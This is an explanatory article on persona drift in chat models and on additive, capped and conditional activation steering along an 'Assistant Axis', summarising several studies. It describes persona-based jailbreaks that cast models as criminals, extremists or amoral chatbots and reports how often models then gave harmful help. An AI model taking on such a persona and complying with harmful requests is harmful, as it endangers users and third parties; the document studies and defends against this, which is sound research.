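# Adding, capping and triggered steering: three ways to hold a language model to its assistant character

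## What persona drift is and how it shows inside a model

Persona drift is the movement of a chat model away from its default assistant character during a conversation. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which teaches it to write in the voice of almost any speaker. In post-training, its developer reinforces one of these voices, that of a helpful and harmless assistant, and the model answers in that voice unless something in the conversation shifts it to another. A model that begins with cautious, professional replies may, many messages later, claim to be the user's only confidant or endorse a delusion it had hedged about earlier.

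Researchers can detect this drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and can counter it by changing those numbers as the model runs. The three main methods are additive steering, which adds the same vector to the activations at every token; activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move; and conditional steering, which acts only when a test detects drift.

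### Tokens, activations and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and updates that list in a series of layers. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80. Each layer uses the token's current list and information from earlier tokens to compute a result, then adds the result to the token's list. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the newest token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

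An activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length one. Researchers have found directions that correspond, at least roughly, to concepts such as refusal or flattery. The projection of an activation on a direction is a number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. One calculates it by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the products. In a toy model with two numbers per token, the activation (8, 9) has a projection of 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 12 on the direction (0.6, 0.8).

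*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) defines a direction of the same name, which runs from a model's average activation while it plays other roles to its average activation as the default assistant. A high projection onto this axis means the model is writing as the assistant, and a low one means it is writing as another character.

Suppose a reply has three tokens, with projections of 12, 7 and 2 on this axis, and the threshold is 8, the lowest value that is normal for the assistant. (These numbers are invented, and real scales differ between models and layers.) The first token is 4 above the threshold, the second is 1 below it and the third is 6 below it. The average is 7, so the reply as a whole seems to have drifted only slightly, even though the first token shows no drift and the third shows a lot.

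Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Code intercepts the residual stream at a chosen layer and alters it, and the later layers compute from the altered values. In the example, additive steering would move 12, 7 and 2 by the same amount. A cap at 8 would raise the 7 and the 2 and leave the 12 unchanged. Conditional steering would first test for drift, perhaps using the average, and change nothing if it found none. Steering requires access to the activations, so the published work uses models whose weights anyone can download.

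### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tracked the projection through simulated conversations with three such models: Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Another language model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that no single model's habits would decide the result. They simulated four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user characters, such as a perfectionist graduate student who turns to the model late at night when the therapist is unavailable. Kimi K2 then generated 20 topics per character, giving 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt, the standing instruction that developers usually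 place before a conversation. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply and over all conversations that had reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis at a middle layer.

Coding and writing conversations moved only slightly and stayed in the assistant's range. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations ended at much lower projections for all three models and all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because the users asked it for particular creative voices. In Llama, philosophical conversations had a stronger effect than therapy-like ones.

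The simulated users are the weak point of the design. Their instructions told them to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", so they are not a neutral sample of the public. But the coding conversations used the same instructions and stayed stable, which suggests that the contrast between topics is real, even if its size would differ with ordinary users. Lu and colleagues had people check whether the transcripts read naturally, and they suggest a study with human users as the next check. They also note that none of their three models was a frontier model or had reasoning training.

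Coding may look stable partly because these chats were short. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after an equal length of meaningless filler. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how well each answer matched the assistant's usual manner. After one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 showed a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 almost none.

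These results do not quite contradict those of Lu and colleagues. Ding and colleagues measured wording, and a model that commits to Python where it would normally disclaim any preference could still be well within the assistant's range on the axis. When they steered a model along one direction in its activations, the score did not recover. The measured effect also depends heavily on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but in a check with five judges, the average gap was positive for some and negative for others.

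### Whether drift builds up

In the therapy and philosophy conversations, the projection tends to fall turn by turn. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work describes models that "steadily drift away" from the assistant. The projection could fall for two reasons. Each turn might push the model a little further from its previous position, or each message might set the position independently of earlier ones, with the projection falling because the messages grow more intimate or more probing.

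Lu and colleagues tested how well a user's message predicts the projection of the model's reply. For each model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the messages' meaning. They then used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict, from the embedding alone, the projection of the reply that followed and, separately, the change in projection since the previous reply. R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the projection but only 0.10 for the change.

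Here p(t) is the projection of reply t, and m(t) is the user message just before it. If each message shifted the projection from its previous value, so that p(t) = p(t−1) + g(m(t)), the message should predict the change in projection well. If each message set the projection directly, so that p(t) = f(m(t)) + noise, the message should predict the projection well but the change poorly. The change would then be f(m(t)) − f(m(t−1)) + noise, and the two f terms would largely cancel because neighboring messages in a conversation resemble each other. The two measured numbers fit the second account, in which each message mostly renews the drift.

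The kinds of message that preceded low and high projections make this plausible. Low projections followed demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its inner experience, requests for a specific authorial voice, and emotional disclosure. High projections followed bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions. In one case study, how-to questions brought Qwen back into the assistant's range after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training) had cast it as a criminal.

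The argument has gaps, though. The embedding was the only input, so the regression cannot show how much the previous reply's projection would have added to the prediction. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so some of the R² probably reflects only broad differences between them, such as that between a coding question and a confession. And, as Lu and colleagues note, the user's message depends on what came before it. A user who writes something desperate at turn 12 may be reacting to the model's reply at turn 11.

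A model of this type keeps no memory between turns except the transcript, so anything that builds up has to build up in the text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions, then fed the model a conversation about machine consciousness written by a different model. By the end, answers to questions on that topic had swapped sides along the direction, while answers to general science questions had barely moved. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming consciousness and one denying it, the representations switched back and forth depending on which part came next. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role that the conversation cues. This is close to the renewal reading,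 except that the cue is the whole conversation and not only its last message.

In other experiments, the earlier turns had more influence. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model played the user while the assistant's side followed a recorded conversation. The model's projection on a "user" direction declined as the turns accumulated, under all four prompts tested. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studied reliability on tasks rather than character, but it also found that earlier turns matter. Rewriting a model's own earlier replies changed its later results even when the history stayed the same length, and some replies mattered far more than others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts an older finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation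 with itself. According to Lu and colleagues, Li's group proposed that the cause was "attention decay", in which the model attends less and less to the system prompt that set its persona.

All of this best fits a model that recomputes its position for every reply from the whole transcript, usually giving the latest message the most weight. If so, correcting one reply will not protect the next, because the next message can shift the model just as much. The correction therefore has to be available at every turn. Correcting a reply may still have some lasting benefit, since the corrected reply becomes part of the transcript that shapes later ones.

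### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model behaves worse when it is away from its assistant character. They built two-turn conversations in which the first turn gave the model one of 275 roles and one of 10 harmless questions, making 2,750 openings at very different distances from the assistant. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, such as a question about how to run a successful ransomware attack. A judge model, which had agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers, decided which replies were harmful.

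The further the first reply projected from the assistant's end of the axis, the higher the rate of harmful second replies tended to be (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The projection accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate between openings. Models at the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers, but far from that end the rate depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, and the demon complied with harmful requests much more often. A moderate correlation is about what one should expect, because the axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant and gives little information about which character it has moved to. The regression on user messages suggests that the harmful request also weakens the correlation, since it is itself a new message and probably shifts the projection before the model answers.

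The experiment also used explicit role prompts to move the model away from the assistant character, and a model told to be a demon is in a different situation from one that has drifted during an hour of sympathetic conversation. The result does support treating closeness to the assistant as a fairly good sign of safety, but distance from it as only a weak sign of danger. A method that raises every low projection will therefore remove harmless characters along with harmful ones.

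## Finding the assistant direction and its normal range

Additive steering needs only the direction that leads toward the assistant, while capping and conditional steering also need the projection below which a reply counts as outside the assistant's normal range. Lu and colleagues measured both from one large set of recorded replies.

### Extracting the axis

The researchers first listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from the ordinary (lawyer, researcher) to the strange (oracle, hive). Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, each telling the model to act as that character. Every role had the same 240 questions, which different characters would answer differently. One example is how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

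For each role, each model answered all 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies, or rollouts. For the default assistant, each model answered the same questions under four neutral system prompts (one was "Respond as yourself") and once with no system prompt, which gave another 1,200.

A model told to be a ghost does not always comply, so a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded each role-play reply from 0 to 3. A 0 meant a refusal, a 1 meant the model declined the role but still offered help, a 2 meant it called itself an AI while showing some of the character, and a 3 meant it played the character fully. Lu and colleagues discarded the 0s and 1s and kept the 2s and 3s apart, so one role could yield two groups, such as "somewhat robot" and "fully robot". They dropped any role with fewer than ten replies in both groups. For each remaining group, they averaged the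 residual stream over all the tokens of all its replies to get a role vector.

At each layer, the Assistant Axis is then a subtraction:

a = d − r

Here d is the mean activation of the default assistant, and r is the mean of the role vectors for fully played roles. Dividing a by its length gives the unit vector onto which activations are projected.

In the toy model with two numbers per token, suppose the default assistant averages (9, 10) and two roles average (2, 1) and (4, 3). The roles' mean is (3, 2), so the difference is (6, 8), which has length 10. Dividing by 10 gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction used in the earlier example. The assistant's average projects at 13.4 on it and the roles' average at 3.4. The gap is 10, the same as the length of the original difference. The length, or norm, of an axis before this division therefore measures how far apart the assistant and the other characters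 lie.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted directions for single traits, such as sycophancy, from descriptions of the trait. They used the directions to monitor and steer models and to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues later applied a similar method to whole characters, and also ran their own pipeline on 240 traits.

A difference between two averages picks up everything that differs consistently between the two sets of replies, which here could include traces of the role prompt as well as the character. The trait vectors offer a partial check. In Qwen, the traits closest to the assistant's end of the axis are transparent, grounded and flexible, and those furthest from it are enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. The axis should capture differences of manner like these.

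### Why not the first principal component

Before doing the subtraction, Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. In all three models, the first component (PC1) had fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between any two models.

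The default assistant was not part of the analysis, but its average fell almost exactly at the consultants' end of PC1. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearest end of PC1, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. A model's characters thus seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble its assistant, and this observation led to the subtraction.

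The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The axis and PC1 have a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. This is high, as Lu and colleagues say, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine similarity very near 0. But the angle between the axis and PC1 at the middle layer could still be as large as about 45 degrees, so they are related but not identical.

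The paper recommends the subtraction because PC1 need not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama 3.3 70B used in the main experiments, the default assistant did not project to one end of PC1, and steering with PC1 gave ambiguous results. The subtraction puts the assistant at one end by construction. The main text describes the axis as "equally as effective" as PC1, but the appendix is the better guide for choosing between them because it reports that capping along PC1 reduced harmful replies less than capping along the axis in both Qwen and Llama.

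The direction seems to form during pre-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the post-trained Gemma's replies to the base model, the version before post-training, the cosine between the two versions was 0.93 for PC1 and above 0.99 for each role's vector. Post-training may mostly move the model to one end of this direction. If so, further fine-tuning might change the assistant's position on the direction more than the direction itself.

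### Which end the percentile starts from

Lu and colleagues projected all 912,000 recorded rollouts onto the axis to get a distribution of values. They searched over layers and over thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and chose the 25th. The default assistant's average reply also falls at about the 25th percentile, so they described the cap as holding the model at the assistant's "typical value".

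This is puzzling at first. Higher projections mean closer to the assistant, and a percentile normally counts up from the lowest value. On that reading, three quarters of the rollouts would be more assistant-like than the assistant's average reply. Yet nearly all of them come from prompts that ask the model to be something else.

The puzzle disappears if Lu and colleagues counted percentiles down from the assistant's end. In the appendix on capping along PC1, they call the 1st percentile a "stricter" cap than the 25th, which supports this reading. The cap sets a minimum, so a stricter cap is a higher one, and the 1st percentile can be higher than the 25th only if the count starts at the top. The 25th percentile would then be a projection that one rollout in four reaches, which is the 75th percentile in the usual ascending order. Their introduction also describes clamping activations that "exceed"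 a normal range, which would be natural wording if the calibration had used an axis pointing away from the assistant.

This is an inference from several passages, since the description of the calibration does not specify which end the percentile is counted from. Anyone reusing the method should confirm the convention in the released code. If the 25th percentile were counted from the lowest value, the floor would fall well within the range of the role-play replies, and the cap would rarely take effect.

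The make-up of the rollouts probably explains why the assistant ranks no higher than the 25th percentile despite its place at the very edge of PC1. The 275 roles account for 275 × 1,200 = 330,000 rollouts, barely more than a third of the total. According to the appendix on PC1, the calibration also used the trait rollouts. The trait pipeline had five pairs of instructions per trait, with one instruction in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. If each model answered all 240 questions under all ten instructions, the 240 traits would add 576,000 rollouts, for a total of 906,000, within one percent of the published figure.

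Many of these replies would sound much like the assistant, because a model told to be methodical, or not to be flippant, behaves much as it does by default. The count also matches the number of rollouts before the judge's filter, so the set probably includes replies in which the model refused its role and answered as itself. The 0.03 figure instead compares the assistant with averages over whole roles, which hide how widely single replies vary.

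The 25th percentile therefore depends on the list of prompts. Calibrating with more ghost prompts and fewer methodical analyst prompts would lower the projection at that percentile, even if the assistant itself had not changed. A threshold based on the assistant's own replies, such as a number of standard deviations below their average projection, would carry over to a new model more reliably.

### How often such a threshold would act

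The assistant's average is an odd place to set the lower limit of a normal range, because if its replies scatter evenly around that average, about half will fall below it without any drift. The cap also applies to single tokens, which vary more than averages over whole replies.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the token projections of ordinary replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. A floor at the average would raise half of the tokens and add 0.40s to the projection, averaged over all tokens. A floor one standard deviation lower would raise 16 percent of them and add 0.08s, and a floor two standard deviations lower would raise about 2 percent and add less than 0.01s. Lowering the floor from the average by one standard deviation therefore removes roughly four fifths of the disturbance to ordinary text, but it leaves mild drift uncorrected.

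Real token projections may not follow a bell curve, so the cap's firing rate needs to be measured. Lu and colleagues do not report it in the main text of their paper, although their 1,200 default rollouts would be enough to compute it. Anthropic's summary describes the range as that of "typical Assistant behavior" and the cap as a light intervention that can leave "most behavior untouched". This could be true of the words the model writes, since a small change to the activations often changes no word at all. It is less plausible for the activations themselves, because the floor is so near the assistant's average.

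A different calibration would make the cap act less often on normal text. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar floor to keep a steered model writing coherent English. It measures the cosine between each activation and a "coherent English" direction, both when the model describes a concept and when it acts the concept out, and sets the floor halfway between the tails of the two distributions. The equivalent for the assistant would be to measure ordinary and drifted replies separately and put the threshold between them. Almost no ordinary reply would fall below the threshold if the two sets barely overlap. If they overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them, which would be useful to know before building a cap or a gate.

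### One model in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues extracted the assistant direction and calibrated its normal range in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested whether the results hold when the same model speaks another language. They repeated the extraction in Qwen 3 32B for English and 30 other languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller sample seems adequate, since their English direction had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, and two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other.

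The cosine between the English axis and each other language's axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Sampling noise explains some of the shortfall from 1, and it is larger in languages the model knows less well. The axes from two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of only 0.886. But if Swahili and English shared the same true direction, noise of this size would still leave a cosine of about 0.93 (the square root of 0.886 × 0.969), far above 0.378.

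The similarity tended to be higher for languages with more text available (ρ = 0.774). Yoo and colleagues estimated the amount of text from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine with the English axis | Role-play replies judged fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
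| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

The last column suggests another explanation, that the model plays roles badly in Swahili or Burmese and leaves too few good replies for a clean average. Yoo and colleagues therefore recomputed every axis without the judge's filter, and the correlation with web share stayed at 0.774. The correlation also held after controlling for the vocabulary a language shares with English and for how finely the tokenizer splits its words, though the tokenizer explained part of the difference. A variant of Chen and colleagues' method gave the same ordering. So did the other two models, although the correlation was clearly weaker in Llama (ρ = 0.482) than in Gemma (ρ = 0.834).

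Chinese is among the best-represented languages, yet its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one and an average of 0.51 with the 29 others, which average 0.79 among themselves. Its axis is also the longest, at 28.3 against 23.2 for English, so the assistant and the role-play characters lie furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Qwen, built by a Chinese company, may have learned a Chinese assistant defined partly by following rules, including rules about political topics.

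### The English threshold abroad

For capping, the position of the default assistant matters more than the angle between the axes. Yoo and colleagues projected each language's average default activation onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53, the layers Lu and colleagues chose for capping Qwen. They then subtracted the English threshold at each layer and averaged the differences. English was above the threshold, and all 30 other languages were below it. Languages with a smaller web share tended to be further below it (ρ = 0.831 between projection and web share).

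A cap that used the English threshold would therefore correct the typical reply in every other language, even when the model is behaving normally for that language. In a language whose projections nearly all lie below that threshold, the cap would raise the projection of almost every token, as additive steering does, but by an amount that varies from token to token. A gate that used the English threshold would detect drift in nearly every conversation.

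A low projection does not prove that the Swahili assistant is closer to misbehaving, because projections depend on the size of the activations as well as their direction. The average size at the middle layer ranged from 123 for Greek to 184 for Chinese. Yoo and colleagues adjusted for size when they compared the lengths of the axes, but not when they compared the default states with the threshold, so part of the gap may come from differences in activation size.

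To look for a link to behavior, they measured how far the model had moved along the English axis from its default in replies that clearly helped with a harmful request. As a fraction of the average activation size, the distance was 0.080 in well-represented languages, 0.072 in the middle group and 0.057 in the least represented. This fits the idea that a smaller shift is enough to move the model out of its assistant character in less represented languages, but each figure is based on two or three languages, and the confidence intervals overlap.

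Yoo and colleagues tested additive steering in nine languages, from Italian to Javanese, but did not test the cap in any language. They used 315 harmful requests per language, each preceded by a translated jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral chatbot. They steered along the language's own axis, the English axis and a random direction, and counted the replies that a judge model rated as clear, useful help with the harmful request.

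Without steering, 51.1 percent of replies gave harmful help. The rate fell to 22.9 percent at the strongest reported steering toward the assistant and rose to 57.7 percent with steering away from it. Using the language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference. With steering away from the assistant, the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help. With steering toward the assistant, it produced less at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest, where it was 1.8 points.

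An English axis therefore seems to steer other languages nearly as well as their own axes do, despite the low cosines. These results are averages over nine languages and may hide a larger loss in Swahili. No human checked the translations, and language models judged the replies in every language, so the small differences between axes are less certain than the large effect of steering.

### What to measure again

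A new model needs its own axis at every layer, because coordinates in one network don't correspond to those in another. Finding these axes takes little work if 30 roles and 50 questions are enough, as they were for English in Qwen. PC1 is a useful check. If the default assistant is not near one end of PC1, as in Llama 3.1, the model may not organize its characters around the assistant, and there is more reason to doubt a cap along the axis.

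The threshold needs to be checked more often. It has to be computed from ordinary replies, using the same model and layer as the axis, and a product that serves several languages needs a separate threshold for each, based on replies in that language. Lu and colleagues measured the default assistant with neutral system prompts or none, but most products add their own. An instruction to be warm and informal could shift the normal range, so the ordinary replies should be collected with the product's system prompt in place.

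Each language needs its own threshold from the start, because with a shared one the correction would act on normal conversations in 30 of the 31 languages tested. A separate axis for each language can wait, since the steering results suggest it would add a few percentage points at most.

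## Adding the same vector to every token

Additive steering is the simplest of the three methods. At a chosen layer, the code replaces each token's activation h with

h' = h + αv

Here v is the unit vector along the Assistant Axis, and α is the fixed strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the assistant, and a negative α pushes it away. Because v has length one, every token's projection onto v changes by exactly α, while the part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same.

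In the toy model with two numbers per token, v is (0.6, 0.8). A shift of 5 adds (3, 4), so the activation (8, 9) becomes (11, 13) and its projection rises from 12 to 17. The three-token reply with projections of 12, 7 and 2 becomes 17, 12 and 7. The first token was already above the threshold of 8 but moves as far as the others, and the third is still 1 below it. The reply's average rises from 7 to 12, so a check based on averages would miss that the third token is still too low. A shift of 6 would bring the third token up to the threshold, but it would also raise the first to 18, well past the assistant's average of 13.4.

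The same thing happens with more tokens. Suppose the projections of ordinary tokens follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and those of drifted tokens have the same spread around an average 2s lower. If the threshold is 1s below the ordinary average, bringing 95 percent of the drifted tokens up to it would take a push of about 2.6s. The same push would move the average ordinary token to a projection that only about one ordinary token in 250 reached before.

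### Choosing the layer and scaling the strength

A shift at one layer carries forward because each later layer receives a residual stream that contains αv. Lu and colleagues steered at a single middle layer and at every token position, including those in the prompt. They measured drift at the same layer.

The best layer for a given model has to be found by experiment. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), which steers models toward personality types, describes a two-stage search. The researchers first tried strengths from −1 to +1 at different layers and picked the layer where the trait score had the widest range. They then varied the strength in finer steps at that layer and discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80 percent of its tasks.

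The strength needs to be set relative to the size of the activations, which differs greatly between models and layers. The models in these experiments rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so the effect of a shift depends on its size relative to the rest of the activation. Lu and colleagues therefore scaled the vector by the average length of the activations at the chosen layer, measured on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. If the average length is 150, a relative strength of 0.1 means α = 15. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, tried strengths of 500 to 5,000 in Gemma but only 50 to 500 in Qwen, because Qwen's activations at layer 32 are smaller.

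The average also hides differences between languages. Based on the lengths Yoo and colleagues measured in Qwen, a fixed α of 15 would be about 12 percent of the typical length in Greek and 8 percent in Chinese, so the same setting would push about 1.5 times as hard in Greek.

### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues first tested whether the axis controls how readily a model takes on another character. They ranked the roles by closeness to the assistant in each of their three models and chose 50 that ranked closest on average, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually play these roles while still identifying as an AI, so a loss of that identity is easy to see. Each role had four system prompts and five identity questions, such as "What is your name?", for 1,000 prompts in total. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, classified each reply by its apparent speaker.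 The main categories were an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman character with an invented name, and a mystical voice.

All three models took on new characters more often when the researchers steered them away from the assistant. Llama did so most often, and its characters were split about evenly between human and nonhuman. Gemma's were more often nonhuman, and Qwen tended to invent human lives. In the role of a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen when it wasn't steered. With some steering it became Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and with more it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted into theatrical, mystical prose.

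This is good evidence that the axis affects behavior and is not merely correlated with it. But the researchers started with characters already close to the assistant and pushed them away from it, so we cannot tell from this test how well pushing toward the assistant restores a model that has drifted far.

### Steering toward the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 pairs of persona prompt and harmful question from a dataset by Shah and colleagues that covers 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 percent of cases, depending on the model. When given only the question, they did so in 0.5 to 4.5 percent of cases.

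Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful replies, and refusals rose slightly in some of the models. Mostly, the model still engaged with the question but turned it toward something harmless. A model playing an extremist, for example, suggested organizing a boycott instead of sabotage. In the multilingual experiment by Yoo and colleagues, which used different jailbreaks, the strongest steering more than halved the rate of harmful help in Qwen, but over a fifth of the replies still gave it.

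Lu and colleagues' sample replies are less reassuring about quality. Some steered answers are bland and no longer address the question, such as general hiring advice in reply to a question about a crime. One Gemma reply to a prompt about self-harm recommended seeking help but also said that drastic measures are sometimes necessary. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that steering can make an answer harmless by the judge's standard without making it good.

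Lu and colleagues also report that steering away from the assistant slightly raised the jailbreak rate and, at high strengths, lowered output quality. In an appendix, they note that Qwen gave nonsensical replies at high strengths more often with the Assistant Axis than with PC1. They benchmarked general ability under capping but not under additive steering, so the paper doesn't directly compare how much the two methods degrade the model in ordinary use.

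A third experiment gives a hint of how a constant push might affect ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axis and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions per phrase at each strength. Steering toward the assistant led to more mentions of therapists and consultants, fewer of religious vocations, and more of traits such as friendly and helpful. It also reduced mentions of being creative, curious or open-minded in Llama, and of being energetic or outgoing in Gemma. A base model describing an imaginary speaker is very different from a chat model helping a user. Still, if the push has similar effects after post-training, it could make a writing assistant less creative, curious or open-minded in every reply, including those that showed no drift.

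### Why too much strength damages the output

The later layers of a model learned to process the activations that the earlier layers produce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Steering Works* that these activations occupy a limited region of activation space, which they call a manifold. A small shift keeps an activation in or near this region, but a large one moves it to a place the later layers rarely or never encountered in training, and they handle it unreliably.

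To test the idea, they separated two effects of steering, which they call preference and utility. For each prompt they used a pair of answers that differ in the target concept, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it measures how far the model leans toward one of them. Utility is based on the sum of the two probabilities, converted to log-odds, and measures how likely the model is to write a valid review at all, favorable or not.

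They ran the experiments on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14, both about halfway through the network. As the strength grew, preference rose in a nearly straight line, then bent, then flattened. Utility was highest near a strength of zero, stayed close to its peak only in a narrow range around it, and then declined before leveling off. To describe both curves, they introduced a factor D(α), between 0 and 1, for how well the later layers can still interpret the shifted activation:

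preference = (gα + k) · D(α) + b

utility = u · D(α) + c

Here g measures how well the steering direction lines up with the concept, and k, b, u and c are constants. For D they chose a curve that falls away smoothly:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

The constant α₀ is the strength at which the shifted activation best fits the usual region, and L and p determine how quickly D falls on either side of it. All three can differ between positive and negative strengths.

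As a made-up example of how the factor works, let α₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, g = 1, k = 0 and b = 0.

| Strength α | D(α) | Preference α · D(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

A strength of 20 has the same effect on preference as a strength of 5, but D is only a quarter as high. Past 10, increasing the strength makes everything worse, including the intended effect.

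These formulas fitted the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. The close fit does not show that the activations left their usual region, because the preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants and D is estimated from the same curves it is supposed to explain. Xu and colleagues note that they mostly studied single attributes such as sentiment and style, and left multi-turn and safety-critical uses largely unexplored.

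However, the account explains why a constant push is wasteful. In the toy model, a drifted token that moves from 2 to 7 may well be returning to the usual range, while the token that moves from 12 to 17 is probably leaving it. If so, much of the damage falls on tokens that were already normal.

The vector may also be part of the problem. The Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages, and Xu and colleagues tested vectors of this type. On a personality classification task, these vectors raised Gemma's accuracy only from 50 to 53 percent, while vectors trained for the purpose reached 97 to 99 percent. The gap was smaller on a power-seeking task, where the difference of averages scored 2.95 and the trained vectors scored 3.30 to 3.62, compared with 1.87 without steering. A trained assistant vector might therefore make the same correction with less damage, but its developer would have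 to decide which replies count as good examples of the assistant.

### Whether strength works as a dial

Raising the strength α does not always give more of the same character, and can steer the model toward a different behavior. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task, and whose sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

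Hewitt's result is best read as a proof that a direction can change its meaning with strength. It gives no estimate of how often this happens to directions that researchers find in the usual way. Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, training them by gradient descent with a penalty that limits unwanted changes to the model's output, whereas nobody sets out to give the Assistant Axis four meanings. He replies that he sees no reason to regard a difference of averages as more natural than a trained vector, particularly since trained vectors tend to steer better. He accepts that some definition of naturalness could exclude his examples and that some directions may behave linearly.

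Directions found in more ordinary ways can also behave unexpectedly. With stronger steering along the same axis, the debugger became Alex Carter and then C-17, so the kind of character changed and not just its intensity. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* studies a model that plays the user and has to decide when to end the conversation. Steering toward the user role at a strength of 0.3 raised the share of conversations the model ended from 48 percent to 67 percent. But the model picked the correct final turn most often at 0.2, in 5.9 percent of cases, and did worse at 0.3 than with no steering. At 0.3 it often left in the first few turns, although the real conversations ended around turn 8.

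Neither the sign nor the size of α can be safely assumed. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that, at each of five strengths from 0.25 to 2.00, a model steered toward a prosocial persona complied with harmful requests at least as often as one steered toward an antisocial persona. A direction that sounds kind is therefore not necessarily safe. Lu and colleagues measured fewer harmful replies when steering along the Assistant Axis, which is much better evidence than the direction's name, but their result applies only to the models and strengths they tested.

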